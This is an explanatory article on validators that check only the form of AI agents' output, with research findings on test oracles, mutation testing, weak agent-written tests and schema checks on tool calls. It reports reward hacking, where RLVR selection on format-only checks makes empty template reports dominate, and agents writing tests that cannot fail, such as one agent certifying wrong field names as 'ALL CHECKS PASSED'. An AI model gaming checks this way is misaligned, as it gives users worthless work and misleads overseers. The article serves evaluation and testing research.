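# Format-only checkers in agent harnesses and the content they reward

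## Test oracles, and what it means to check form without content

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code interpreter. When the agent finishes, another program usually decides whether to accept the work. Many of these programs test only the form of the output, such as whether it parses, whether it has the required sections, and whether a citation follows each claim. These tests often don't show whether the output is correct.

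Take an invented case. A town council wants a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, in four sections: Summary, Costs, Emissions and Recommendation. The developer who runs the agent has no time to read every report, so she writes a program that accepts any report meeting four conditions:

```
has_headings(report, ["Summary", "Costs", "Emissions", "Recommendation"])
and word_count(report)  >= 800
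and table_count(report) >= 1
and link_count(report)  >= 3
```

Here is a report that meets them. Each heading is followed by the sentence "This section considers the matter in detail and finds that it is important", repeated sixteen times, for a total of 832 words excluding the headings. The Costs section also has a table with a single row, containing "Item 1" and "1". Three links at the bottom all lead to the same search engine's home page. The program accepts the report, though the council learns nothing about buses from it.

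### Harness, validator, oracle

Developers call the software around the model a *harness*. It gives the agent its task and tools, runs it, and decides whether to accept the result. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the framework that manages model calls and tool use, while *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) uses it for the system that scores an agent. The same software often does both jobs, so it is convenient to have one word for both.

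The *validator*, or checker, is the program inside the harness that returns a pass, a fail or a score. Papers also call it a verifier, a grader or a reward function. Yin and colleagues point out that an agent needs to find only one valid solution to a task, whereas a validator has to accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones.

In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. William Howden, whose 1978 work introduced the term, later defined it as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness" (quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense). His examples included tables, values worked out by hand, and informal descriptions of requirements. The developer's four-line program is also a test oracle, and so is the reward function of an agent benchmark. Chen argues that benchmark builders have adopted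 the software without the testing methods that go with it. In Chen's account, every test run uses the reward function, but nobody tests it because it defines success.

### The oracle problem

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (Howden, 1978) describes two ways to study testing. One looks for situations in which tests can formally prove a program correct, and the other counts how often different testing strategies reveal the errors in a collection of programs. Both require someone to know which outputs are wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives the usual statement of this problem, which is how to distinguish a system's correct behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Researchers had by then worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but none of their advances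 showed whether the output for a generated input was right.

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* describes an extreme but common case, in which people write a program to find out an answer they don't already know. The bus report is like this, because the council doesn't know the answer and the developer could write down the right recommendation only by doing the study herself.

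Agents are harder to test because a single request can have many acceptable answers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", so an assertion has to allow legitimate variation and still catch real failures. Benchmark authors avoid this problem by preparing a reference result for each task by hand. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, observes that a deployed service usually has no such reference, and that a benchmark's oracle always returns a verdict, whether or not that verdict is valid.

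Checking form avoids most of this difficulty. Barr and colleagues use the term *implicit* oracles for checks that rest on general knowledge, such as the knowledge that a crash is nearly always an error. An implicit oracle needs no specification or domain knowledge, and it applies to nearly every program. A heading counter is similarly easy to reuse. The one the developer wrote for bus reports would work, with new heading names, on reports about malaria or bond yields. To check the claim that the new batteries cost 4.2 million euros, her program would have to find the claim in the prose, look up the price in a source she trusts, and apply some tolerance. Most of that work would be useless for the next report. Where no document or earlier program can supply the expected answer, a person has to read the output, and Barr and colleagues treat that labour as a burden in its own right.

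Weyuker noted that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine, which can never exceed 1. *Metamorphic relations* extend this idea to properties that must hold between several runs of a program. For example, the results that a program for the exponential function returns for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1. The bus report allows a similar check, since the rows of its cost table should add up to the total in the Summary.

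This kind of check does read the content, but it tests whether parts of the output agree with each other, and they can agree and still be wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which builds tasks for agents that operate ordinary computer applications, reports this problem in its own automatically produced verifiers. Of the 135 final verifiers that the pipeline accepted, 76 referred only to values computed during the run, so a run with consistent but incorrect values could pass them.

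### Format-only checks

The failure in the bus example has an exact description. Let *y* be an output and *s(y)* the structure that the checker reads from it. The check is *format-only* if its verdict is a function of *s(y)* alone:

*v(y) = g(s(y))*

For the developer's program, *s(y)* records which headings occur and the number of words, tables and links. The function *g* compares these with the thresholds, so if *s(y) = s(y′)*, then *v(y) = v(y′)*. An excellent bus report can have the same headings and counts as the filler. The program must then give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

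Stricter thresholds do not help. If the developer raises the minimum to 2,000 words, the agent repeats the filler sentence forty times per section. The new minimum changes *g*, but the problem is in *s*, which omits everything the council wanted to know.

If *s(y)* could be the entire text with its meaning, every check would count as format-only, because every program's verdict depends only on what the program reads. So *s* has to stand for features that one can hold fixed while making the content true, false or meaningless. A program that tests whether each link leads to a live page is a borderline case. It looks beyond the document, but it is still format-only with respect to the claims in the text, since one could rewrite every sentence without changing the verdict.

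Testing theory has a concept closely related to *s(y)*, called *oracle data*. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, use this term for the part of a program's state that an oracle considers. They say oracles are rarely sound in practice because this data is limited, so an oracle misses faults that appear only in variables outside it.

"Sound" has a precise meaning here. Barr and colleagues imagine a ground truth *G* that always gives the right answer, and compare an oracle *D* with it:

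- *D* is sound if *D* accepts only what *G* accepts, so that a pass is sufficient for correctness.
- *D* is complete if *D* accepts everything that *G* accepts, so that a pass is necessary for correctness.

A *false pass* is an incorrect output that the validator accepts, and it breaks soundness. A *false rejection* is a correct output that the validator rejects, and it breaks completeness. Papers usually call these false positives and false negatives.

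The council asked for four sections, so a report without an Emissions section has failed, and the heading test checks a necessary condition. The developer chose the 800-word minimum as a stand-in for thoroughness, though the council never asked for it, so the word count test falsely rejects a sound report of 700 words. A format-only check tests a necessary condition only where the task itself requires the structure.

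Testing necessary conditions is reasonable. Rejecting broken JSON (a common text format for structured data) takes a parser little compute and is nearly always right. The mistake is for a harness to accept or reward output just because its form has no defect. DevelopSense recommends thinking of an oracle as a means of recognising a problem, since a pass from a fallible oracle proves nothing, however often it recurs. This advice was written for testers, who can keep looking for problems after a check passes, but in an automated harness usually nobody does.

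Completeness alone is worth very little. Staats and colleagues note that an older formal framework for testing required only that an oracle accept correct programs, and an oracle that returns "pass" for everything meets that requirement. To guard against this, Yin and colleagues score validators by adding the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected and subtracting 100, so a validator that always accepts or always rejects scores 0. Chen uses *known-answer controls*, outputs whose correct verdict is certain in advance. For instance, an episode in which the agent accomplishes nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. The filler report would have been such a control, and the developer could have typed it in a few minutes.

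### Mutants, and the adequacy of an oracle

Controls show whether a validator gets the extreme cases right. To find out how much it misses in between, testers use *mutation testing*, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward published in 1978. In the original form, the tester starts with a program she assumes is correct and makes many copies, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate change, such as an "and" turned into an "or". She runs the test suite on each mutant, and any that fails a test is "killed". A test kills a mutant only if it executes the altered line, the change disturbs the program's internal state, the disturbance reaches the output, and the test checks that part of the output.

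The method also applies to validators if one mutates outputs instead of programs. Suppose the developer has a good 1,100-word bus report and makes five altered copies.

| Change to the good report | Is the result wrong? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the heading "Emissions" | yes | fail |
| Change the battery cost from 4.2 to 42 million euros | yes | pass |
| Reverse the recommendation | yes | pass |
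| Point one link to an unrelated page | yes | pass |
| Write "4.2 million" as "4,200,000" | no | pass |

The last copy is an *equivalent mutant*, meaning that its text differs from the original but is just as correct. The validator should accept it, so the count excludes it. The *mutation score* is the share of known-wrong mutants that the validator rejects, here one out of four, or 25%.

Only the copy with a changed *s(y)* failed. A format-only check can never kill a mutant that leaves the structure unchanged, so a mutation score is hard to interpret without knowing how the mutants were made. If the developer had deleted a heading in one copy, the only table in another and all the links in a third, her program would have scored 100%. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit that was revised to address this problem. The first audit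 used conspicuous changes, which the verifier rejected. Because such easy controls can overstate reliability, the audit moved to harder mutants. One altered a single value deep inside the output and kept the surrounding schema, and another shifted all the numbers coherently, which would defeat a consistency test. The verifier disagreed with the expected label in 9 of 1,200 cases. The valid outputs it rejected were equivalent mutants that divided the same surface into small pieces in a different way.

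Mutation can also target other parts of the apparatus. *AgentAssay* (2026) mutates the agent, counting prompts, tool configurations and the choice of model as part of its "source code". Yin and colleagues alter one check inside a validator and require the verdict to change for at least one test case. If none changes, the cases are too uniform to show whether that check works.

*Code coverage*, the more familiar measure of a test suite, is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. It doesn't measure the quality of the oracle, since a suite can execute every line under an oracle that always passes. Staats and colleagues therefore propose judging the oracle by a separate *oracle adequacy criterion*, or judging tests and oracle together. A small example shows why. In each round of a loop, a program copies `temp` into `out`, then sets `temp` to twice the new input. According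 to the specification, `out` should equal the previous round's input (or 0 in the first round), so the doubling is a fault. Inputs range over the hundred whole numbers from −49 to 50. The probability of detecting the fault is as follows.

| Tests | Oracle checks `out` only | Oracle checks `out` and `temp` |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tests of one round | 0 | 1 |
| One random test of two rounds | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

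A one-round test executes every line of the program, but the doubled value doesn't reach `out` in one round, so a hundred such tests find nothing with the narrower oracle. A single two-round test misses the fault only if its first input is 0. With the wider oracle, the ranking of the two sets of tests reverses. It therefore makes little sense to call a set of tests good or bad without naming its oracle, and Staats and colleagues redefine mutation adequacy as a property of the pair, requiring that for every mutant the oracle signal a fault on at least one test. Likewise, adding tasks or runs per task to an agent benchmark does not help detect a fault that lies outside what the validator reads.

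### Indifference to content and selection against it

A false pass is a mistake about one output, but it matters more when somebody trains a model on the verdicts. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model this way, using rewards that a program computes by checking the model's outputs. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as sample, verify and update. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, the validator scores each of them, and the update makes outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Reward hacking* is a rise in the measured reward without any improvement at the intended task. Selection alone can cause it, even if the model isn't trying to cheat.

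Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of an agent's reports are empty templates and the rest have substance. Templates pass the validator 95% of the time, and substantive reports pass 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 reports, an average of 47.5 empty ones and 285 substantive ones pass, so empty reports make up about 14% of those that pass. If the developer trains the model only on the reports that pass, and the new model produces the two kinds in the same proportions, its share of empty reports rises from 5% to about 14%.

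Each round multiplies the odds (the number of empty reports per substantive report) by the ratio of the pass rates, 0.95 / 0.30 = 3.17.

| Rounds of training | Empty reports | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33% |
| 1 | 14% | 39% |
| 2 | 35% | 52% |
| 3 | 63% | 71% |
| 4 | 84% | 85% |

A developer who watches only the right-hand column sees an agent that gets better every round.

A format-only check can select against substantive reports even though, by definition, it gives the same verdict to any two reports with the same structure. In a real collection of outputs, structure and content vary together, so the pass rate for each kind of report depends on how often its structure is acceptable. A substantive report may fail because it quotes a passage with a stray symbol that breaks the table, or because it gives its sources in footnotes when the program counts only links, whereas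 a template produces the same structure every time.

If both kinds of report pass equally often, whether at 95% or at 30%, the multiplier is 1, and selecting on the check's verdicts keeps the share of empty reports at 5% in every round. The verdict of such a check does not depend on content, so it still lets through plenty of worthless work and does not reward the model for producing anything better.

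Rad and colleagues derive the same dividing line for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for RLVR. They define *J* as the pass rate of good outputs minus the pass rate of bad ones, and find that the share *p* of bad outputs changes at the rate

*dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²*

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* settles the direction. Bad outputs die out if *J* is above zero, hold steady at zero, and take over below it. With substantive reports as the good ones, the invented example has *J* = 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65. The speeds differ, because keeping only the passes depends on the ratio of the two rates and GRPO on their difference, and the factor *p*² makes GRPO slow while bad outputs are still rare. In both cases the direction turns on which kind passes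 more often.

A high rate of false passes does not by itself predict harm from training, because a lenient test suite may accept many wrong programs and still accept correct ones at a higher rate. For such suites, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) predicted no growth in wrong answers and found none.

The invented example oversimplifies by holding both pass rates fixed. Training would also favour well-formed substantive reports over ill-formed ones, so the substantive reports' pass rate would rise from 30%. If it reached 95% after two rounds, matching the empty reports' rate, the share of empty reports would level off at 35%, because the share doesn't change when the pass rates are equal.

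## Tests that run code but assert little

Programmers found this fault in ordinary software tests long before agents existed. A test runs code on an input and then makes *assertions*, which are statements about the result that must be true for the test to pass. These assertions are the test's oracle, but a test can run a lot of code and assert almost nothing about the result.

Suppose the developer from the bus example has a function that averages suppliers' price quotes, and a test for it:

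```
def average_price(quotes):
    total = 0
    for q in quotes:
        total = total + q
    return total / len(quotes)

def test_average_price():
    result = average_price([3, 5, 10])
    assert result is not None
```

`None` is Python's null value, which a function returns if it has no return statement. The right answer here is 6. The test runs every line of the function, so coverage is 100%, but most mutants survive.

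| Change to the function | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Start `total` at 1 | 6.33 | pass |
| Subtract each quote instead of adding it | −6 | pass |
| Multiply by the number of quotes instead of dividing | 54 | pass |
| Always return 0 | 0 | pass |
| Delete the return statement | `None` | fail |
| Divide by 0 | crash | fail |

The test kills two of the six mutants, a mutation score of 33%. The last mutant would fail even without an assertion, since Python stops the program. The assertion is a format-only check, because it depends only on whether there is a result. With `assert result == 6`, the test would kill all six.

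### Which code reaches an assertion

Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Checked coverage*, proposed counting only the statements that contribute to a value that an assertion checks. Their tool records a run of the test suite and works backwards from each assertion. It collects the statements that produced the checked value, the statements that produced their inputs, and the conditions that decided whether these statements ran. Checked coverage is the share of the program's statements collected this way. For example, a function might return the larger of two numbers and also add 1 to a counter of calls. A test of the returned number also runs the counter line, so ordinary coverage counts that line, but checked coverage counts it only if an assertion depends on the counter.

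One of their examples comes from Jaxen, a Java library for querying XML documents. A test gave a parser a list of valid expressions but never checked what the parser returned. Statement coverage of the parser was 83%, and checked coverage was 0%. The test was a sensible way to confirm that the expressions were valid, because the parser would have raised an error at an invalid one. But no other test in the main suite ran this parser, so it could have returned nonsense without any test failing.

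Adding one assertion that the parser's result was not null raised checked coverage from 0% to 65%. The metric records whether a result reaches an assertion, regardless of how strict the assertion is, so the null check on `average_price` gets a full score. Schuler and Zeller acknowledge that a tester could raise the score by asserting that an object equals itself. They recommend the metric to developers who want to find gaps in their tests, but advise managers not to use it to evaluate testers.

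Across seven established Java projects, statement coverage ranged from 36% to 99% and checked coverage from 14% to 73%. The widest gap was in XStream, with 94% statement coverage and 28% checked coverage, partly because XStream manipulates memory in a way the tool could not trace. Schuler and Zeller then deleted assertions at random to see how each measure changed. Removing three quarters of them lowered checked coverage by 36% on average and the mutation score by 29%.

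Without any assertions, the test suites still detected 54% of the mutants they had detected before, mostly because the altered programs crashed. A mutation score therefore includes errors that the Java runtime would have caught anyway, so a suite with weak assertions can still get a respectable score.

### Methods whose bodies can be deleted

A cruder experiment is to delete a method's entire body and run the tests again. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, call a method *pseudo-tested* if the tests execute it but none of them fails when its body is removed. In their example, a calculator starts at 0, and a test adds 6 and asserts that the total is even. The test covers every statement and branch, but emptying the `add` method leaves the total at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

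If the method returns a number or text, the tool substitutes a constant, such as 0 in one mutant and 1 in another. It counts the method as pseudo-tested only if the tests pass with both. Since each method needs at most two mutants, analyzing a medium-sized project takes a few hours.

Niedermayr and colleagues applied this to 14 open-source Java projects. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, a replication by Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), reports that the share of pseudo-tested methods in the original study ranged from 6% to 53%. Niedermayr and colleagues considered the share acceptable for unit tests, which exercise one method or class, but not for system tests, which run a large part of the program and compare only the end result. A harness that judges an agent's work by its final output resembles a system test because many steps contribute to the output and the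 comparison may not detect changes in most of them.

The replication covered 21 Java projects and 28,808 methods, 2,540 (9%) of which were pseudo-tested. The share was below 7% in 14 of the projects but reached 46% in SCIFIO, a library for scientific image formats. Nearly all of SCIFIO's cases were in one class that writes metadata into medical images. The tests ran that code but never checked the metadata. None of the 7,598 ordinary mutants the researchers' tool created there caused a test to fail.

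Vera-Pérez and colleagues also picked out eight specific defects in the projects' test suites. Only one was a missing input. In the other seven, the oracle was absent, too weak or in the wrong place. Three of them show how this happens:

- In Apache Commons Codec, a test called a comparison method on a list of name pairs and had no assertion. When the researchers added the assertion that every pair should match, the first pair failed, because the test data had been wrong all along.
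- In Apache Commons IO, a method copies data to two output streams, and the test asserted that the two streams were equal. With the method emptied, both streams were empty, and so still equal.
- In Apache Commons Collections, a test expected an error and was written so that it also passed if no error occurred.

The second is the consistency problem from the bus report's cost table.

Developers from three projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the researchers and thought only 30 were worth the effort of testing better. A method can be pseudo-tested even if it has a high mutation score. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, the tests killed all 69 ordinary mutants of one method, each of which crashed the program, yet all the tests passed when the researchers deleted the method's body.

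### The dispute over coverage

Coverage might still be a useful guide if suites that execute more code also detect more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests, 1,000 at each size, with sizes ranging from 3 tests to as many as 3,000. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed, then used Kendall's τ to compare how the two measures ranked the suites. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

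When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, the correlation (τ) between statement coverage and mutants killed was between 0.81 and 0.95. But a larger suite both executes more code and kills more mutants, so they repeated the comparison among suites of the same size, and the correlation fell for every program. For the date library Joda Time it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage. They concluded that low coverage can reveal untested code, but that a coverage target is unlikely to produce an effective suite.

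Other researchers objected to the comparison. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that a developer usually has one suite to evaluate, not many for the same program. Across a large set of projects, it found that statement coverage predicted mutation scores better than the other kinds of coverage did. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should not hold suite size fixed, because developers raise coverage by adding tests.

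Both sides can be right, because coverage gives some indication of how good a suite is when size isn't controlled, but not much of which of two equally large suites is better. Neither result is much evidence about weak assertions, because every suite in the experiment drew on the same developer-written tests. The suites therefore differed in which code they ran, but hardly at all in how carefully they checked it. Inozemtseva and Holmes also treated any mutant that the full suite missed as equivalent to the original program, which removed up to 35% of the mutants in one program. This would usually have removed mutants in pseudo-tested methods.

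### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

Most of this evidence comes from mutants, but real mistakes often span several lines. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after accounting for coverage. About 73% of the real faults were *coupled* to mutants, meaning that tests able to expose the fault also killed mutants that other tests had missed. The rest included faults that developers had fixed by changing an algorithm or removing code, which a one-line edit imitates poorly.

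The main objection to mutation scores is the one Inozemtseva and Holmes raised against coverage. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found that mutation scores correlate weakly with the detection of real faults once suite size is held constant. They also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, but hand-made faults seemed harder to detect than real ones, which is a complication for anyone who plants errors by hand.

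A mutation score is a poor predictor of how many real faults a suite will catch. The surviving mutants are more useful because each can point to a specific gap, such as the battery cost that the bus validator didn't check.

### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

The main obstacle to mutation testing is time, since each mutant requires another run of the tests. For one module of AspectJ, an extension of the Java language, Schuler and Zeller needed about 20 hours for mutation testing and 82 minutes for checked coverage. Someone then has to review the surviving mutants and discard those that are equivalent or trivial.

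Google moved mutation testing into code review, where a colleague reads each change before it joins the shared code. Goran Petrović and Marko Ivanković, who built the system, described it in 2018. The system mutates only the lines a developer has just changed, skips lines that no test executes, and makes at most one mutant per line. It also skips lines they call "arid", such as those that write to a log, because developers rarely want a test for them. Reviewers see the surviving mutants as comments beside the code and can mark one as not useful. The team uses those reports to improve the filter.

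*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes two filters that Meta has used for tests written by language models. One system, TestGen-LLM, keeps a generated test if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. The null check on `average_price` would meet all three conditions if no other test ran that function. A later system, ACH, generates mutants that represent a particular class of mistake, such as a breach of privacy, and then generates tests that kill them. It makes relatively few mutants because it looks for ones that the existing tests miss, and it uses a language model to remove equivalent mutants.

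### Tests written by coding agents

Coding agents now write tests along with the code, and a reviewer who sees test files in a pull request (a proposed change to a code repository) may take them as evidence that the change works. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined what such files assert. Their data cover 33,596 pull requests that five agents made between December 2024 and July 2025. For each test file in a pull request, they combined all the lines the agent had added, searched them for the assertion patterns of common testing tools, and gave the file one of eight grades.

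| Grade | What the added lines contain |
|---|---|
| Weak 1 | no assertion |
| Weak 2 | only checks that something exists or is not null |
| Weak 3 | only true-or-false assertions, with no value compared |
| Weak 4 | only checks that the code made certain calls |
| Weak 5 | only a comparison with a stored snapshot of earlier output |
| Strong 1 | a comparison with a specific value |
| Strong 2 | a check of an error, a type, or whether one thing contains another |
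| Strong 3 | two or more different kinds of strong check |

Of 86,156 graded test files, 80.2% were weak. This figure overstates the problem because a two-line edit to an existing test file gets the lowest grade even if the file already has good assertions. For newly created files, where the added lines are the whole file, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also produced 65% of the pull requests, so it dominates the pooled figure.

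Strong oracles were less common when the agent was adding a feature (18.2% of files) than when the task was about tests (24.9%) or fixing a bug (25.6%). Banik and colleagues suggest asking for verification explicitly instead of treating it as part of a feature request. The figures are consistent with that advice but don't establish that it works, because the researchers could not see the prompts. The study also had no comparison group of human programmers, and its agents date from 2025.

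Human review did not obviously make up for weak tests. Maintainers merged 72.6% of the pull requests whose tests were all weak and 59.7% of those with the highest grade. The pull requests with the highest grade were much larger and went to more popular projects. After adjusting for these differences and for the agent, task and language, the researchers found that the odds of merging were 28% higher for the highest grade.

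Counting assertion patterns can't show whether an assertion is right. Suppose an agent writes `average_price` with the multiplication error from the table above, runs it, sees 54, and writes `assert result == 54`. The test gets a strong grade because it compares a specific value, and it has full statement and checked coverage. Mutation testing doesn't help, because it uses the existing program as the reference. If a mutant repairs the function by changing the multiplication to a division, the test kills it. Banik and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that recorded what the code did instead of what it should do. The pattern count can also undervalue a test, since a test with no assertion still fails if the code crashes.

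More recent agents can write much stronger tests that still miss some faults. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small web services from written specifications and test its own work. Its tests had a median mutation score of 95%, and its programs were correct in all 15 runs. The researchers then ran the same tests on versions with 46 planted faults, and the tests detected 85% of them on average. Two of the faults tied a record to a user's current login session, when the specification tied it to the user. The agent had programmed this correctly every time, but its tests never detected either fault. Another copy of the model, given the specification but not the first copy's conversation, wrote tests that detected these two faults in 6 of 10 attempts.

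### Agents' checks on their own work

Agents also check their work informally as they go, and often use the result to decide whether to stop. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 faults that a language model looks for in the full record of an agent's run. One of them, `format_only_check`, applies when an agent checks only surface properties of its output, such as whether a command ended without an error, JSON parses, or a file has the right number of lines, so a wrong result in the right format would pass. Another, `tests_cannot_fail`, covers tests that would pass even if the code were wrong.

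They applied the list to 36 difficult command-line tasks. The judging model found format-only checks in 14% of runs by K2-Horizon, a large model, and 36% of runs by the smaller Qwen3.6. It found tests that cannot fail in 18% of K2-Horizon's runs and 58% of Qwen3.6's. In another condition, the agent proposed eight actions at each step and a more capable model chose one. This lowered Qwen3.6's rate of format-only checks by 10 percentage points and its rate of tests that cannot fail by 17, but neither rate changed significantly for K2-Horizon. These results are one model's judgements of a small set of tasks. Bhandari and colleagues support them by reporting that runs that solved the task received fewer flags on average.

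In one example, Qwen3.6 had to merge user data from three files and report conflicting values under the names `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`, but it used `a`, `b` and `c`. It then wrote a check that looked for `a`, `b` and `c` and printed "ALL CHECKS PASSED!". The model choosing between the agent's proposed actions accepted this as verification and picked the action that submitted the work. The benchmark's program looked for `source_a`, didn't find it, and failed the run.

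## Tool calls and forms checked against a schema

A developer can prevent mismatched field names like Qwen3.6's by giving the agent and the validator the same description of the format. For JSON, that description is usually a *schema*. JSON stores data in *objects*, which are sets of named fields whose values can be text, numbers, lists or other objects. A schema, also written in JSON, lists the fields an object may or must have and restricts their values.

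A *tool call* is a JSON object in which the model names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments. The harness checks this object against the tool's schema before running the tool.

### What a schema can express

Suppose the bus developer gives her agent a tool that asks a supplier for a price quote. A council clerk tells the agent to request a quote from Northline for 12 electric buses, with a reply by 30 April 2027. The tool has this schema, in which `enum` lists the allowed values and the last line forbids any other field:

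```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "supplier": {"enum": ["Northline", "Velora", "Castan"]},
   "fuel":     {"enum": ["electric", "diesel"]},
   "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 200},
   "reply_by": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}},
 "required": ["supplier", "fuel", "quantity", "reply_by"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The agent makes this call:

```
{"supplier": "Velora", "fuel": "diesel",
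 "quantity": 120, "reply_by": "2026-04-30"}
```

The call satisfies the schema even though every value is wrong. The schema would have rejected a quantity written as "twelve", a hydrogen bus, a missing date or an extra field for the colour.

A better schema for this tool would not help, because the validator doesn't have the clerk's request. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), the current draft of the standard, requires a validator's verdict to depend only on the schema and the input. A program may look things up elsewhere, but the draft treats that as a separate kind of verification. *Understanding JSON Schema* (Droettboom, 2023) explains that a schema cannot contain arbitrary code, so it also cannot express some relations between values within the object. Droettboom expects a complex format to need a structural check followed by a semantic one written in an ordinary programming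 language.

| Requirement | Can a schema express it? |
|---|---|
| The quantity is a whole number from 1 to 200 | yes |
| If the fuel is electric, the call also names a charger type | yes |
| The total equals the unit price times the quantity | no, it needs arithmetic on two fields |
| The reply date is in the future | no, it depends on today's date |
| The quantity is the one the clerk asked for | no, it depends on the request |

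A schema can also fix a field to a single value. If the developer wrote one that allowed only the quantity 12, it would check that field's content as well as its format, but she would need a new schema for every request.

Some schemas check less than they appear to. In the draft standard, the `format` keyword is mainly a label that a validator may ignore, so a reply date of "soon" could pass. Validators should also treat as labels any keywords they don't recognise, so a misspelled `minimum` sets no limit and raises no error.

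Model providers can enforce a schema while the model is writing through *constrained decoding*, in which software excludes at each step any token (a short piece of text) that would break the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes an option that guarantees valid tool inputs in this way. If the harness then validates the call against the same schema, the call always passes, so passing is no evidence that the call is right. The enforced schema can also be weaker than the one the developer wrote. According to *Structured outputs*, most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove limits such as `minimum` from the schema they send and add them to the field's description. Only some of the libraries check the response against the original limits afterwards.

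*Agent Seer* (2026) is a pipeline that generates tool-use scenarios from the tools' specifications. Its evaluation sorted 360 faulty sets of arguments by their worst defect, which was an inaccurate value in 223 sets and an irrelevant argument in 44. The other 93 had wrong formats, types or names, or missing arguments, so a schema could have caught at most about a quarter of the faulty sets.

### Fuzzing a tool-call verifier

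*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of malformed or unusual inputs to find out how it fails. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to the verifiers that compute rewards for RLVR. The tool-call part of the study used three toy tools, which schedule an event, send an email and run a search. For each task, a program generated bad calls of eight kinds:

- missing fields
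- extra fields
- the wrong tool name
- wrong argument values
- values that make no sense for the argument
- duplicate field names
- malformed JSON
- JSON embedded in other text

Two verifiers then checked every call. The loose one checked only that the required fields were present, though a full schema can check more. The strict one compared the tool name and argument values with the correct ones, rejected extra and duplicate fields, and required the output to be a single JSON object with nothing around it. A call that only the loose verifier accepts is a candidate exploit and shows which check is missing. In ten runs of 500 bad calls each, the loose verifier accepted 87% on average and the strict one accepted none.

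Ray also added the strict verifier's checks one at a time.

| Newest check | False passes out of 500 | Calls it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 437 | 63 |
| Tool name | 374 | 63 |
| Argument values | 187 | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 | 63 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 | 62 |
| Exactly one JSON object | 0 | 62 |

Comparing argument values removed about three eighths of the calls, while every other step removed about one eighth. The program generated eight kinds of bad call, so the size of each step probably depends on how many kinds the new check detects. The result doesn't show that wrong values are the most common error in practice.

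Some of the checks in the table need the right answer, and others don't. A developer can test for required, extra and duplicate fields, and for a single object, without knowing what the user asked for. These four structural checks removed 250 of the 500 bad calls. The checks on tool name and argument values, which compare the call with a known correct one, removed the other 250. A harness with only the structural checks could therefore have accepted up to half of the bad calls.

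Duplicate fields can make a validator approve one call while the tool runs another. Suppose a request for buses gives `quantity` twice, first as 12 and then as 120. If the validator's parser keeps the first value and the tool's parser keeps the second, the harness approves 12 buses and the supplier receives a request for 120. Dusseault and colleagues leave the behaviour for such objects undefined, so a validator that follows the standard may keep either value.

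The last 62 calls are harder to classify. They passed the checks on tool name, values, extra fields and duplicates, so their only fault was apparently that the output wasn't a bare JSON object. Ray counts them as wrong, although a harness that extracts the object from the surrounding text might well have run the right call.

A further experiment measured how quickly a search finds an exploit. The search drew outputs from a fixed pool of templates and received only the verifier's reward as feedback. With the loose tool-call verifier, it found a rewarded wrong output within two queries in 98 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all 100. With the strict verifier, it never found one. Random sampling would explain the speed under the loose verifier, since 87% of bad calls pass and two random draws would include a passing one about 98% of the time.

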